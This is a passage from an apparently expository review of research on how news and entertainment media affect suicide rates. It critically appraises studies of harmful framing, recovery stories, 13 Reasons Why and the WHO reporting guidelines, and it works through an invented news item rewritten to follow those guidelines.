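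In Toronto, articles about a celebrity's suicide and articles that named a method in the headline were associated with more suicides, and both associations remained after adjustment for other features. The results for framing were mixed. A message of hope made no visible difference to suicides in the following week. Articles that gave a single cause were followed by a rise in suicides slightly less often than other articles, the opposite of what one would expect from the guidelines. Only 47 articles glorified suicide, and the confidence interval for them is consistent with anything from a large reduction to a modest increase.

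Calling suicide inevitable is the one harmful framing that stands out, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.97, but only 44 articles used it. Suicides rose after 26 of them, compared with the 19 expected at the overall rate of about 44%. A difference of seven articles is weak evidence for a rule, especially if several appeared in the same week.

The most striking protective result was for articles that described the person who had died unfavourably, for example as a criminal. After adjustment, the odds ratio for suicides not falling after these articles was 0.54 (0.35 to 0.83). Suicides fell after 52 of the 91 (57%), compared with about 42% of articles overall. Articles about murder followed by suicide showed a similar pattern. Domaradzki also found in his review that the deaths of famous villains didn't lead to imitation.

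This fits the theory that readers imitate people they identify with or admire. It is weaker evidence about framing. Newspapers describe a murderer unfavourably mainly because he killed someone, so the person and the event differ as well as the tone. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers would need to compare favourable and unfavourable articles about the same death. Advising journalists to criticise the dead would be a bad idea anyway, because it would hurt bereaved families and might discourage people with suicidal thoughts from telling anyone.

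The Toronto study is less precise than its number of articles suggests. The publications carried about 30 articles a week, so each death fell in the follow-up week of about 30 articles. The city had about 4.5 suicides a week, so one extra death could turn "no change" into "rise" for many of those articles. The results are unstable when the data are split in half. For articles about one method, the odds ratio was 2.47 in 2011 and 2012 and 0.83 in 2013 and 2014.

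Suicides were less likely to rise when more articles about suicide had appeared in the previous two weeks, a result that conflicts with almost everything else known about publicity. The study's design may partly explain it, because the researchers counted articles over a period that included the earlier comparison week. If an unusually large number of people died by suicide in that week, newspapers would have had more to report. The number of suicides would probably then have dropped back towards its normal level, and the coverage would seem to have caused the fall.

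In *Is the narrative the message?* (2022), Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues reanalysed the same articles, testing whole stories instead of separate features. They classed 2,882 articles as having a harmful narrative and 355 as having a protective one, and tracked suicides for four weeks. Suicides rose or levelled off after the harmful articles, fell after the protective ones and barely changed after the remaining 3,130.

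Their title describes a test of narrative, but nobody had coded the articles for narrative, so they built a substitute from the existing features. An article counted as harmful if it reported a celebrity's suicide, or anyone else's suicide along with the method. This category is therefore based on the person portrayed and method detail. An article counted as protective if it contained something helpful, such as an alternative to suicide, and mentioned no suicide or attempt. The two groups therefore report different events. Protective articles also became more common, rising from 54 in 2011 to 130 in 2014, while the number of harmful ones stayed about the same. Anything else that changed in Toronto over those years could therefore have contributed to the difference. The result supports the view that articles about suicide don't all have the same effect, but it can't show what would happen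 if a journalist reported the same death with a different narrative.

### Teenage clusters and a century of reporting

Gould, Kleinman and colleagues, in *Newspaper coverage of suicide and initiation of suicide clusters in teenagers*, compared communities instead of articles. They studied 48 US communities that had a suicide cluster among people aged 13 to 20 between 1988 and 1996, before social media. They matched these with 95 control communities in the same states, where someone of a similar age had died by suicide but no cluster followed. They read the local newspapers for the days between the first and second deaths in each cluster, and for the same number of days after the death in each control community.

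Every community in the comparison had lost a young person, so a death alone can't explain why only some had clusters. Newspapers in the cluster communities published an average of 7.42 stories about suicidal individuals, compared with 5.14 in the communities without clusters. Their stories were also more likely to be on the front page, to have the word suicide or the method in the headline, and to describe the person and the death in detail. Exposure and content differed together, as they usually do, so their effects can't be separated in this comparison.

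The number of stories varied so widely that the standard deviation in the cluster communities, 10.02, was larger than the average. A simple comparison of the two averages would therefore not be statistically significant. Gould and colleagues used a regression model and report a probability below 1 in 10,000 that chance would produce such a difference, so the strength of the result depends heavily on the model. The popularity of the student who died could also explain the difference, because a very popular student's death may lead to more newspaper stories and also distress more classmates, including those who never read the newspaper.

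In *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism*, Mestas and Arendt (2023) had 17 coders read 14,638 articles published between 1819 and 1899 by 20 newspapers in present-day Austria. The coders scored each article for information about the method, information about the location, personal details and prominence. On all four scores, the average article became worse by the standards of suicide prevention, mostly in the second half of the century. Over the full period, the suicide rate there rose from about 4 to about 19 per 100,000.

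Mestas and Arendt then combined the four scores with two measures of how many articles appeared. The six measures rose together so closely that a single number captured 69% of their variation. This combined number rose fastest in 1867, and the suicide rate rose fastest in 1872. In a time-series model, the combined number also predicted yearly increases in the suicide rate.

A five-year lead is consistent with the press having contributed. But very few articles survive from the early decades, and some years have none, so Mestas and Arendt used a smooth S-shaped curve in the model instead of the yearly scores. A smooth curve can't show whether an especially bad year for reporting preceded an especially bad year for suicides. Anything else that grew along a similar curve in the 1860s, such as cities, factories or the thorough registration of deaths, might predict the suicide rate about as well.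 The model controlled for consumer prices, democracy, religious freedom and several other indices, but not for the growth of cities or industry.

Although the study is large, it also provides little evidence about framing, because none of its four scores measures whether an article approved of suicide, romanticised it or explained it by a single cause. And because it merges quality with quantity, it cannot show whether quality matters separately. Arendt had already found, in *Reporting on suicide between 1819 and 1944*, that the quantity of Austrian coverage alone followed the peaks and troughs in the suicide rate.

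### Method detail and normalisation

A report could influence a vulnerable reader by passing on knowledge or by changing an attitude.

The first pathway depends on cognitive availability, which is how easily a method comes to mind as something a person could use. Mestas and Arendt explain that information about a method can work as a shortcut in a decision, by introducing some readers to the method and reminding others of it. If this pathway is real, reporting a method should raise suicides by that method more than suicides overall. This fits the pooled increases after celebrity suicides, which were 30% for the reported method and 13% overall.

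The clearest example comes from parts of East Asia, where a method that had been almost unknown spread as newspapers covered it. In a 2005 study described by Mestas and Arendt, Chan and colleagues interviewed people who had survived an attempt by this method. Nearly all had learned about it from the press, which had described it vividly and favourably. The interviews are good evidence of where people learned about the method, but they can't show how many people would otherwise have lived, since some might have used another method. They also lack a comparison group, which matters because in a city with an active press, most people who know about anything new have probably read about it in a newspaper, whether or not it affected them.

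The coverage in this example combined method detail with approval. We can't tell from the interviews whether a neutral article with the same facts would have done as much harm as a favourable one, or less.

The content studies from Austria and Toronto don't test this pathway well because they counted suicides by all methods together, and a switch from one method to another would leave that total unchanged. That may be why a detailed description of a method had no significant association with deaths in either place. In Toronto, articles about some methods preceded more suicides and articles about others preceded fewer, so "mentions a method" may be too broad a category to be useful.

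Normalisation, the attitude pathway, means making suicide seem a usual or expected response to trouble. Social learning theory predicts this harm. A report can normalise suicide without describing how anyone died. Suppose the item about the councillor had given a dispute at work as the reason for her death and added that such deaths were now to be expected in local government. Cutting method detail from newspapers would not change such an item.

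The National Academies record a list of risky features of suicide reports, drawn up by the epidemiologist Madelyn Gould. It includes presenting suicide as unavoidable, suggesting that someone will be next, and presenting suicide as a political issue, for instance as a result of job stress. It also includes showing a grieving family in a way that an angry young reader might see as a reward.

Some of the coded features come close to normalisation. In Austria, suicides tended to rise after articles that mentioned an epidemic, described several suicides or claimed that the social problems behind suicide were growing. When the researchers put all the significant features into one model, those three associations were no longer significant. The association with repeating public myths remained significant, but only 11 articles repeated them. The Toronto result for inevitability is also consistent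 with normalisation and rests on 44 articles. Normalisation therefore remains a serious possibility, but the evidence is far too limited to estimate its size.

Researchers could distinguish the two pathways by looking at which deaths rise. Method detail should mainly raise deaths by the reported method, whatever the reader's circumstances, while normalisation should raise deaths by any method, especially among people with the kind of trouble the article describes. To test this, researchers would need to code both features in the same articles and count deaths by method and by group. That would require data on far more deaths than occur in one city over a few years.

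### Why the features are hard to separate

Newspapers that use one discouraged feature tend to use the others. *Investigating the impact of parallel media engagement initiatives on suicide reporting* compares 150 articles from Canadian broadsheets with 150 from Israeli tabloids. The tabloid articles more often mentioned a method (65% against 25%), reported a celebrity's suicide (29% against 8%) and gave a simplistic reason for the suicide (63% against 28%). A third of the tabloid articles glorified suicide, compared with fewer than 1% of the broadsheet articles. If suicides rose after the tabloid articles but not after the broadsheet articles, the cause could be any of these differences, or the difference between the two countries.

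Prominence is the worst complication in studying framing. In an imaginary country where framing has no effect, suicides rise by 6% after any front-page article and by 1% after any article on an inside page.

| | Sensational articles | Restrained articles |
|---|---|---|
| Front page | 80 articles, 6% rise | 20 articles, 6% rise |
| Inside page | 20 articles, 1% rise | 80 articles, 1% rise |
| All articles | 100 articles, 5% rise | 100 articles, 2% rise |

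The whole difference in the bottom row comes from where the editors put the articles. A researcher who saw only that row would wrongly conclude that sensational framing more than doubles the rise in suicides. Comparing front-page articles only with each other makes the difference disappear, and a regression model in effect does this when it adjusts for prominence.

The adjustment is only as good as the measure of prominence. Suppose that, whatever their framing, front-page stories that ran for one day were followed by a 4% rise in suicides, and those that ran for a week by an 8% rise. If three quarters of the sensational front-page stories ran for a week but only a quarter of the restrained ones did, the average rises are 7% and 5%. Even after the researcher adjusts for front-page placement, sensational framing falsely appears to add two percentage points. The newspaper studies also did not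 measure coverage on television, radio or social media.

Adjusting for exposure can also understate the harm caused by framing. A dramatic headline may lead more people to read and share an article, and a model that holds exposure constant will leave out the harm from that added exposure.

Testing many features adds to the uncertainty. The Toronto researchers tested at least 35, once for rises in suicides and once for falls. In 70 tests at the 5% level, three or four would be significant even if newspapers had no influence. The features with the largest estimates are often the rarest, such as public myths in Austria and inevitability in Toronto, and estimates for rare features are the most likely to be extreme by chance. Sisask and Värnik (2012), in *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention*, reviewed 56 articles on the subject and warned of possible reporting bias, which would leave too many positive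 results in the published record.

None of these studies recorded whether the people who died had read the articles. In interviews with people who survived an attempt, 37% of the 43 who had seen news coverage of suicide said that it had influenced their attempt. These answers offer some evidence, but people trying to make sense of an attempt may overrate or underrate the effect of something they read.

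Collecting more text will not solve these problems by itself, because a country has only one suicide count per day, however many posts people write. Machine learning can, however, measure rare features and daily changes in exposure much better, because it can code millions of posts, far more than any team of readers could. Metzler, Baginski and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Potentially Harmful and Protective Suicide-Related Content on Twitter*, noted that large, systematic studies of content were lacking, and used machine learning to sort posts into categories. In 2024 Metzler and colleagues applied the approach to broadcast media.

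The number of separate events is also limited. *Copycat effects after media reports on suicide* uses each person reported on, not each article, as the unit of study. In 11 years, the 13 largest Austrian newspapers named 179 people who had died by suicide. A researcher comparing sensational and restrained coverage would have to find pairs among those 179 who were equally famous and whose coverage was equally prominent and gave the same amount of detail about the method.

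## Recovery stories, and stories of death meant as warnings

Researchers who run a trial write the stories themselves instead of searching old newspapers for comparable ones. For ethical reasons, most trials test recovery stories, and they measure suicidal ideation instead of deaths.

### Eight trials, pooled

Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, looked for every randomised trial of a recovery story up to September 2021. Eligible trials used stories without a death or a near-fatal attempt and showed the control group something unrelated to suicide. The team found eight, six from Austria and two from Australia, with 2,350 participants. They obtained each participant's answers from the original researchers, which let them analyse the same kind of person in every trial.

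The main analysis covers six trials in which someone tells their own story, and it includes only participants with some vulnerability to suicide. In three trials, "vulnerable" meant scoring above the median for suicidal thoughts. In the other three, it meant a recent attempt, marked symptoms of depression, or strong identification with the person in the story. Many of these people would not have seemed at high risk to a doctor.

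Among the 569 vulnerable people who answered the follow-up questions, the recovery story reduced suicidal ideation by 0.22 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.39). The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. It is often about 1.1 on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6, which would make the reduction about a quarter of a point. A randomly chosen reader of a recovery story would have a lower score than a randomly chosen reader of an unrelated text about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the story had no effect.

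| What participants read or watched | What the control group saw | When measured | People | Effect on ideation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article about a man helped by a crisis line | Article on a local planning dispute | At once | 51 | −0.16 (−0.72 to 0.41) |
| Video of a young woman on her depression | Video on vaccination | At once | 90 | −0.51 (−0.94 to −0.08) |
| Interview with a doctor who had been suicidal | Interview on preventing influenza | At once | 165 | −0.28 (−0.58 to 0.03) |
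| Suicide prevention websites | Boy Scouts website | 1 week | 79 | −0.14 (−0.67 to 0.40) |
| Article on coping with a crisis | Article on a local planning dispute | 1 week | 21 | −0.42 (−1.38 to 0.53) |
| Three-hour documentary on men and suicide | Documentary on the brain | 4 weeks | 163 | −0.02 (−0.33 to 0.29) |

The review describes a benefit that lasts up to four weeks, but the table gives little support for that. The table's only trial with a four-week follow-up tested an Australian documentary, *Man Up*, and found practically no difference. A later review, *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men*, also lists that trial among those with no significant effect on suicidal ideation. When each trial is weighted by its precision, the three that measured ideation immediately average about −0.3, and the three that measured it a week or more later average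 −0.08, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.18. Chance could explain the gap between these averages, but most of the evidence for a benefit comes from questionnaires that people filled in minutes after reading.

The benefit also seems to be limited to vulnerable people. Across all 1,138 participants in the same six trials, the effect was −0.06 (−0.24 to 0.11). This may be partly because people who hardly ever think about suicide cannot improve their scores on the questionnaire. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues had planned to report results by level of vulnerability, and decided only after registering the study to make the vulnerable group their main analysis. That analysis is the only one of their three on suicidal ideation with a significant result. The third, which added stories told by peers and professionals, gave −0.13 (−0.28 to 0.01).

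Recovery stories had no clear effect on whether people would seek help. In four trials with 362 vulnerable people, the difference was 0.14 standard deviations toward seeking help, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.43.

Members of the review team had run all eight trials, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Outside raters found none of the trials at high risk of bias. A statistical test showed no sign of missing studies, but such tests rarely detect anything with only eight trials.

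### People with recent suicidal thoughts

For *Effects of suicide awareness materials on individuals with recent suicidal ideation*, Niederkrotenthaler and Till (2019) recruited 266 adults who had thought about suicide or attempted it in the past year. Each read one of three two-page articles online. In the first, a woman named Martina describes how she came close to an attempt, called a crisis line and worked through the crisis with a counsellor. In the second, an expert on suicide prevention gives advice and tells much the same story about a patient. In the third, Martina campaigns for a local infrastructure project. All three articles included a box promoting the crisis line.

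Participants rated 23 reasons for not dying by suicide, such as still having many things left to do, from 1 (not at all important) to 6 (extremely important). The researchers reversed the scores so that higher scores mean higher risk. Participants answered before reading, immediately afterwards and a week later, but 140 of the 266 did not return for the last questionnaire.

After a week, readers of Martina's story scored 0.71 points lower than the control group (0.14 to 1.27). Readers of the expert's article scored 0.14 points lower, which could easily be due to chance. The trial suggests a personal story works better than an expert's advice, but the intervals for the two articles overlap a lot.

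The figure of 0.71 is the midpoint between two very different results, 1.55 points lower among people who had recently attempted suicide and 0.13 points higher among people who had only thought about it. The statistical model gave the two results equal weight, although only 38 of the 176 people in this comparison had made an attempt. Weighting them by group size gives a reduction of about 0.23 points.

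Much of the 1.55 difference existed before anyone read anything. Among people with a recent attempt, those assigned to Martina's story began with an average of 3.7 and those in the control group with 4.4. Over the week, the first group's average fell by 0.75 and the control group's rose by 0.09, so a fairer estimate of the effect is about 0.84. That would still be a large benefit from a two-page article, in the group that most needs help. But only about 25 of these people answered the final questionnaire, so another trial would have to confirm the result.

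The 2022 meta-analysis seems to have used the wrong group from this trial. Its figures for suicidal ideation, including an average of 3.88 among six people with a recent attempt, match the published results for the expert's article. Martina's readers with a recent attempt averaged 3.07. Correcting this would probably make the pooled effect slightly larger, but so few people are involved that the change would hardly matter.

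### Psychiatric patients

None of the eight trials took place in a psychiatric hospital. Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, recruited 172 patients in Vienna, nearly all of them inpatients, and excluded anyone at imminent risk. Of these patients, 92 read an interview with someone who had called a crisis line and recovered, and 80 read an article about a citizens' campaign. The interviewee was always the same sex as the patient, to encourage identification. The patients completed similar questionnaires before reading, immediately afterwards and a week later.

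The results depended on the diagnosis. Patients with affective disorders, such as depression, had slightly less suicidal ideation than the control group a week later, by 0.17 points (0.03 to 0.33). Patients with other diagnoses had slightly more ideation immediately after reading, by 0.24 points (0.06 to 0.42). The paper is inconsistent about whether this increase was statistically significant. The interval in its abstract excludes zero, but its discussion describes the increase as just short of significance.

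The trial had only 73 patients without an affective disorder, and the researchers found no single diagnosis that explained the increase. Subgroup differences in small trials often disappear when someone repeats the study. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that recovery stories are harmless for everyone. For a short time, the story also lowered patients' mood and made them more willing to call a crisis line.

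### Experts with and without personal experience

In most trials, the recovery story and the control text have hardly anything in common. Till, Arendt and colleagues (2018) compared much more closely matched texts in *Effect of Educative Suicide Prevention News Articles Featuring Experts*. They assigned 545 adults from the general population to read one of three articles and analysed data from 527. One group read an interview in which a suicide expert disclosed past suicidal thoughts, another read the same interview without the disclosure, and a third read an article unrelated to suicide.

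Suicidal ideation fell after both versions of the interview, by 0.25 standard deviations with the disclosure and 0.16 without it. Knowledge about suicide prevention rose by about 0.7 in both groups. The two versions did not differ significantly, so the trial did not show that the expert's personal experience added any benefit. The falls in ideation are changes from the same people's scores before reading, so they are not directly comparable with the pooled effect, which compares readers with a control group.

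That average could hide a benefit for vulnerable readers. In the 2022 meta-analysis, the more vulnerable half of the participants averaged 2.81 after reading the version with the disclosure and 3.02 after the unrelated article. The published totals imply an average of about 3.05 for the version without the disclosure. If the two versions are labelled correctly in the meta-analysis, the disclosure may have helped the vulnerable readers it was meant for. But this comparison was unplanned and doesn't adjust for the groups' scores before reading, so it is only a reason to test the idea in a future trial.

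### Social media posts and newer trials

Arendt, Till and colleagues (2025), in *Social media influencers and the Papageno effect*, tested much shorter messages. They invented an influencer, modelled on a real person who survived a suicide attempt, and showed 180 Austrian adults ten of his posts about hope and recovery. Another 174, the control group, saw ten posts about the Boy Scouts. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average score for suicidal thoughts fell from 2.03 to 1.33 among those who saw the recovery posts and barely changed in the control group (1.89 to 1.86).

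This is about 0.7 standard deviations, three times the pooled effect in vulnerable people, even though the sample came from the general public. It seems too large to take at face value. Participants answered the same questions a few minutes apart, and those who had just seen ten posts about surviving a crisis could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. The posts didn't explicitly call on people to seek help, but participants in that group said they were more willing than before to seek it from every source on the list, from parents to religious leaders. Their willingness may really have changed, or they may have given more positive answers to everything. The researchers also recruited partly through one author's social network and analysed only people who finished the survey.

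*Young adult perspectives on media content related to suicide in South India* (Armstrong, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Chennai, India, with a more informative design. The researchers assigned people aged 18 to 29 to three groups. One group read three articles about suicide prevention, with expert opinion, corrected myths and messages of hope. A second read the same articles with short accounts by young adults who had coped with suicidal thoughts. The third read about diabetes. The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, which funded the work, presents the second group in *Determining the effects of protective suicide content in the print media* as a test of whether personal stories add any benefit. Comparing the first two groups would show what the stories contribute when the topic is the same.

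The researchers had not published the trial's results by May 2026, but they had published interviews with 20 participants, who found the articles hopeful and were surprised that such articles existed. Their surprise is understandable, since an earlier study of Indian newspapers found one hopeful story of survival among more than 1,600 articles on suicide. But 18 of the 20 had had no suicidal thoughts in the past year, and the interviews did not compare the two versions. In the United States, Harness, Gardner and colleagues showed filmed recovery interviews to young adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts (*A "Papageno" Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults*, 2025). Their pilot study had no control group, so it can show whether viewers found the films acceptable but not whether the films helped.

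Together, the trials make it fairly likely that a recovery story slightly and briefly reduces suicidal thoughts in vulnerable people. They usually compare the story with a text on an unrelated topic, so the two texts differ in topic as well as framing. The evidence on deaths comes from studies of whole populations.

### A song about a crisis line

In 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song whose title was the phone number of the national crisis line (the number is now 988). Arendt and colleagues describe the song as being about a person who calls the line and gets through a suicidal crisis. It spent several weeks in the top three of the US charts, and Logic performed it at the MTV Video Music Awards. It has probably reached more people than any other recovery story.

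In *Association of Logic's hip hop song "1-800-273-8255" with Lifeline calls*, Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021) studied the song's effect. They used the number of Twitter posts about the song to find the 34 days on which it received most attention, around its release and two televised awards ceremonies. They fitted a time-series model to several years of daily data and compared its predictions for those 34 days with the actual numbers. The crisis line received 9,915 (6.9%) more calls than the model predicted, and there were 245 (5.5%) fewer suicides.

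After the celebrity deaths that Shaman and colleagues studied, calls and suicides both rose. After the song, calls rose and suicides fell, as we would expect if a recovery story helped people. The evidence for more calls is strong, partly because listeners could learn whom to call from the song and its title. The evidence for fewer deaths is weaker. The 95% interval for the decrease runs from 36 to 453 deaths, or 0.8% to 10.1%, so the true decrease could be very small. The estimate would also include the effect of anything else that lowered suicides on those days.

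The extra calls are unlikely to explain the whole decrease in deaths. There was one fewer death for every 40 extra calls, which seems too large an effect when most callers would have survived anyway. If the decrease is real, most of it probably came from people who heard the song and did not call. They might have identified with the person in it, talked to a friend, or found that friends were readier to listen. Part of the decrease may instead be chance. The study also can't separate the effect of the story from the effects of the singer's fame and the phone number.

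Studies of ordinary news coverage offer some support. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues knew of four that looked for a link between suicides and media portrayals of suicidal thoughts, which are usually stories of recovery. Three, including the 2010 Austrian study, suggested fewer suicides afterwards, and one found no association.

### *13 Reasons Why*

The month before Logic's song came out, Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama series about a teenage girl who has died by suicide and left recordings for the people she blames. Its makers defended it as helpful too, saying it would raise awareness and get young people talking about suicide, bullying and sexual assault. Many specialists in suicide prevention thought it would do harm.

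Two studies of American death records found a rise in suicides among young people. Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association between the release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and suicide rates*, used monthly data to forecast suicide rates after the release. In April 2017 the rate among people aged 10 to 17 was 28.9% higher than forecast. Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019), in *Association of increased youth suicides in the United States*, counted 94 more suicides than expected among people aged 10 to 19 from April to June that year, an increase of 13.3%. Neither study found a similar rise in older people, who were less likely to watch the series. Sinyor, Williams and colleagues (2019) also reported an increase among young people in Ontario, Canada.

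The two American studies count many of the same deaths, so they do not independently confirm each other. Their results also differ on who was affected. Bridge and colleagues found a significant rise only in boys, although identification theory implies a larger effect on girls, who had more in common with the main character. In the other study, the proportional increase was larger in girls.

In *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide following release of 13 Reasons Why*, Daniel Romer (2020) disputed the result. Suicides among young Americans had been rising for about a decade, and if a forecast underestimates such a trend, suicides will exceed it even if the series had no effect. After adjusting for the trend and for the correlation between one month's rate and the next, he found that the rise among boys in April was no larger than the rise in March, although Netflix did not release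 the series until March 31. The rate among girls rose slightly in April alone, but the rise was not statistically significant.

Bridge and colleagues replied that Romer had not followed the core principles of a reanalysis, and Romer defended his method. His point about March is hard to dismiss. Netflix was already advertising the series that month, but it would be odd if the advertisements did as much harm as the series itself. But his null result for girls doesn't show that they were unaffected, because suicide is rare at that age and a monthly count can easily miss a moderate increase. The number of suicides among young people was unusually high in spring 2017, and the series may well have contributed, but these data can't show how much.

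A German television drama gives clearer evidence that a film with an educational purpose can do harm. The drama, broadcast in 1981 and again in 1982, portrayed the suicide of a 19-year-old student. *The Werther effect after television films* (Schmidtke and Häfner, 1988) found that suicides by the method shown rose after the broadcasts, most of all among young men of about the student's age. The second broadcast had a smaller audience and a smaller effect. The increase recurred when the film was shown again and was concentrated in the people most like the main character, which a rising trend or a single bad month would not explain.

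### Why a warning can fail

A writer's intention can affect a reader only through what is in the story. Suppose the item about the county councillor ended by reporting that, after her death, the council finally investigated how her colleagues had treated her. The journalist might mean this as a warning to employers, but a reader with the same trouble at work could conclude that her death achieved what her complaints had not.

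*13 Reasons Why* has the same problem. It shows the girl's death as a terrible loss, but her recordings also make people listen to her and feel guilty, and she asks an adult at school for help and doesn't get it. Social learning theory predicts that viewers learn from an action's consequences as well as from the action itself, so a death that brings attention or justice could encourage imitation even if every character regrets it. In 2019 Netflix removed the scene of the death, which took out the method detail, but the death still achieves the same things in the plot.

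Nobody has tested this explanation in a trial by showing people the same death with different consequences. The studies of the two dramas can't test it either, because both dramas showed how the person died, and that may have caused most of the harm. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues observe that the well-meant stories associated with more suicides typically featured a particular suicide or a method rather than hope and recovery. That supports the advice to build a prevention story around someone who lived, but it doesn't show whether presenting a death as pointless could make a story about it safe.

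### Saying that suicide is common

Prevention campaigns often begin with the number of people who die by suicide or think about it. Till, Arendt and colleagues write in *The role of the narrative in educative suicide awareness materials* that experts disagree about whether this is wise. Some want to raise awareness by showing how common suicide is, while others fear that this makes suicide seem normal and would prefer to tell people where to find help. The fear is reasonable, because people judge what is acceptable partly by what they think others do.

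*The impact of educative news articles about suicide prevention* (Till, Tran and Niederkrotenthaler, 2020) reports an experiment with 425 people. Two groups read the same interview with a prevention expert, but in one version the headline and highlighted quotations stressed that suicide is common, and in the other that it is preventable. A third group read an unrelated article. Afterwards, both interview groups believed suicide was more common than the control group did. They did not differ from the control group, or from each other, in suicidal thoughts, stigmatising attitudes or willingness to seek help.

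An article about preventing suicide therefore seems able to raise readers' estimates of how many people die by suicide, even under a hopeful headline. The trial found no sign that believing suicide is more common leads to suicidal thoughts, but it would probably have missed a small effect. Its participants also came from the general population, and the belief might matter more to someone who is already considering suicide.

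Very short messages may also carry a risk. In the trial of Martina's story, the control group read only about the local campaign and saw the box promoting the crisis line. Their suicidal ideation rose by 0.15 points straight after reading (0.03 to 0.28) and was back to its starting level a week later. Niederkrotenthaler and Till think these participants may have been disappointed, because they had signed up for a study that would mention suicide and got an article unrelated to their troubles. But the researchers can't rule out that the box upset some participants, and they cite two earlier studies in which brief appeals to seek help seemed to have unwanted effects on vulnerable people. Every group in the trial saw the same box, so the trial can't show whether it did harm. To find out, researchers would have to give people at risk the same article with and without the box.

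## What reporting guidelines ask for, and what they have achieved

Reporting guidelines are voluntary advice to journalists on how to cover suicide. The WHO published the first international set in 2000 and revised it in 2008, 2017 and 2023 with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Many countries have their own, broadly similar versions, and some press bodies have added them to their codes of practice.

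According to Scotti Requena and colleagues, the early editions concentrated on limiting harm by advising journalists to avoid drama and detail, so that a report of one death would not lead to others. Later editions also encourage recovery stories and say more about working with people who have been suicidal or bereaved. This change followed the research. According to the WHO, the first evidence that a news story might prevent suicides came from the Austrian study of 2010, two years after the second edition. The 2023 edition aims to guide coverage of particular deaths and to encourage journalists to write about coping and recovery at other times.

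The people who write the guidelines also do much of the research on them. Jane Pirkis led the 2008 edition, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler co-led the 2017 and 2023 editions, and both co-wrote the 2026 meta-analysis by Scotti Requena and colleagues. They know the evidence very well, but they are evaluating their own advice.

### The 2023 recommendations, sorted

The WHO divides its 14 recommendations into dos and don'ts. The table sorts them by what they change in a report.

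| What changes | Recommendations, shortened |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Don't make suicide the top story or repeat such stories unduly |
| Method detail | Don't describe the method; don't name the place or give details of it |
| Framing | Don't sensationalise, romanticise or normalise suicide, or present it as a solution; don't reduce it to a single cause; don't use sensational language in headlines |
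| Added help | Say where to find help; give accurate facts about suicide and prevention; tell stories of coping and seeking help |
| Care for people | Take care when interviewing people who are bereaved or have been suicidal; recognise that the work may affect journalists |
| Several of these | Take particular care with celebrity suicides; don't use photographs, footage, recordings or links; don't report details of a suicide note |

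Added help also affects a story's framing, but it has its own row because an editor can add it without changing the account of the death.

The WHO states that repeated and high-profile coverage has the strongest association with imitation, but only one of the 14 recommendations is purely about exposure. Under that recommendation, newspapers should put the story in the middle of an inside page, broadcasters should not lead with it, and websites should avoid live blogs and turn off or moderate comments.

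The framing rules are mostly based on how a vulnerable reader might understand the death. If an article blames a suicide on the end of a relationship, readers going through a breakup may identify with the person who died. The phrase "unsuccessful suicide" implies that death is the desirable outcome. The WHO prefers "increasing suicide rates" to "suicide epidemic". It also advises against articles that present myths alongside facts, because readers tend to remember the myths.

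### One report, rewritten

Suppose that the newspaper's first draft of the item about the county councillor had been worse. This version is also invented, and names no method or place:

*Row drove councillor to suicide*

*A county councillor, aged 52, committed suicide on Sunday because of a dispute with colleagues. A friend said that she was at peace now. Hers is the third such death this year in what residents call a suicide epidemic. Her last message to her family is on page 3.*

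The editor plans to run it at the top of the front page with a large photograph, and to follow it up every day that week. Applying the rules one by one gives these edits:

| First version | After the edit | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the front page, with daily follow-ups | One item on an inside page | Exposure |
| Large photograph | No photograph, or a small one with the family's permission | Exposure, framing and care for people |
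| Headline with the word "suicide" and a cause | "County councillor dies aged 52" | Framing |
| "Committed suicide" | "Died by suicide", which doesn't imply a crime | Framing |
| "Because of a dispute with colleagues" | "No single event explains a suicide" | Framing, with some loss of information |
| "At peace now" | Colleagues say that they will miss her | Framing |
| "The third such death" in an "epidemic" | Nothing, since three deaths don't establish a trend | Framing, with some loss of information |
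| Her last message | Nothing | Framing and care for people |
| No information about help | A crisis line, and a sentence about how crises pass | Added help |
| A reporter phones her sister the same evening | The reporter waits, and shows her the text before printing it | Care for people |

The item now reads:

*County councillor dies aged 52*

*A county councillor has died by suicide, her family said on Tuesday. Colleagues said that they would miss her and praised her work for local schools. No single event explains a suicide. A suicidal crisis is often short, and support at the right time can save a life. Anyone who is struggling can call the county's crisis line, which is open day and night.*

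Most of the edits change only the framing of the death, but some also remove facts. The dispute is the hardest case, because readers would have good reason to want to know if the council had ignored complaints about bullying. The rule forbids reducing a suicide to one factor, so a journalist could still write "She had been in a dispute with colleagues, but a suicide always has several causes", which keeps the fact and changes the framing.

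None of these edits adds the recommended story of coping, because the councillor died. The WHO encourages journalists to include such stories even when reporting a death, so the newspaper could interview someone who has recovered from a crisis. The WHO advises against presenting that person as heroic, because a reader in crisis may feel unable to do the same.

If suicides fell after a newspaper switched from the first version to the second, nobody could tell which of the ten edits was responsible. Most evaluations of guidelines have this problem, because journalists receive the rules as a package.

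### Vienna and the rest of Austria

The best-known evidence that guidelines save lives comes from Vienna. Suicides on its subway rose steeply between 1984 and mid-1987, when sensational reports were common. A working group of the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines and began talks with the media. *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994) reports that these suicides fell by 75% in the second half of 1987 and that the decrease lasted for five years. The review *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* (Belur, Sherry and colleagues, 2024) cites 19 suicides in the first half of 1987 and three in the second, a fall of 84%, so the 75% presumably comes from a different comparison.

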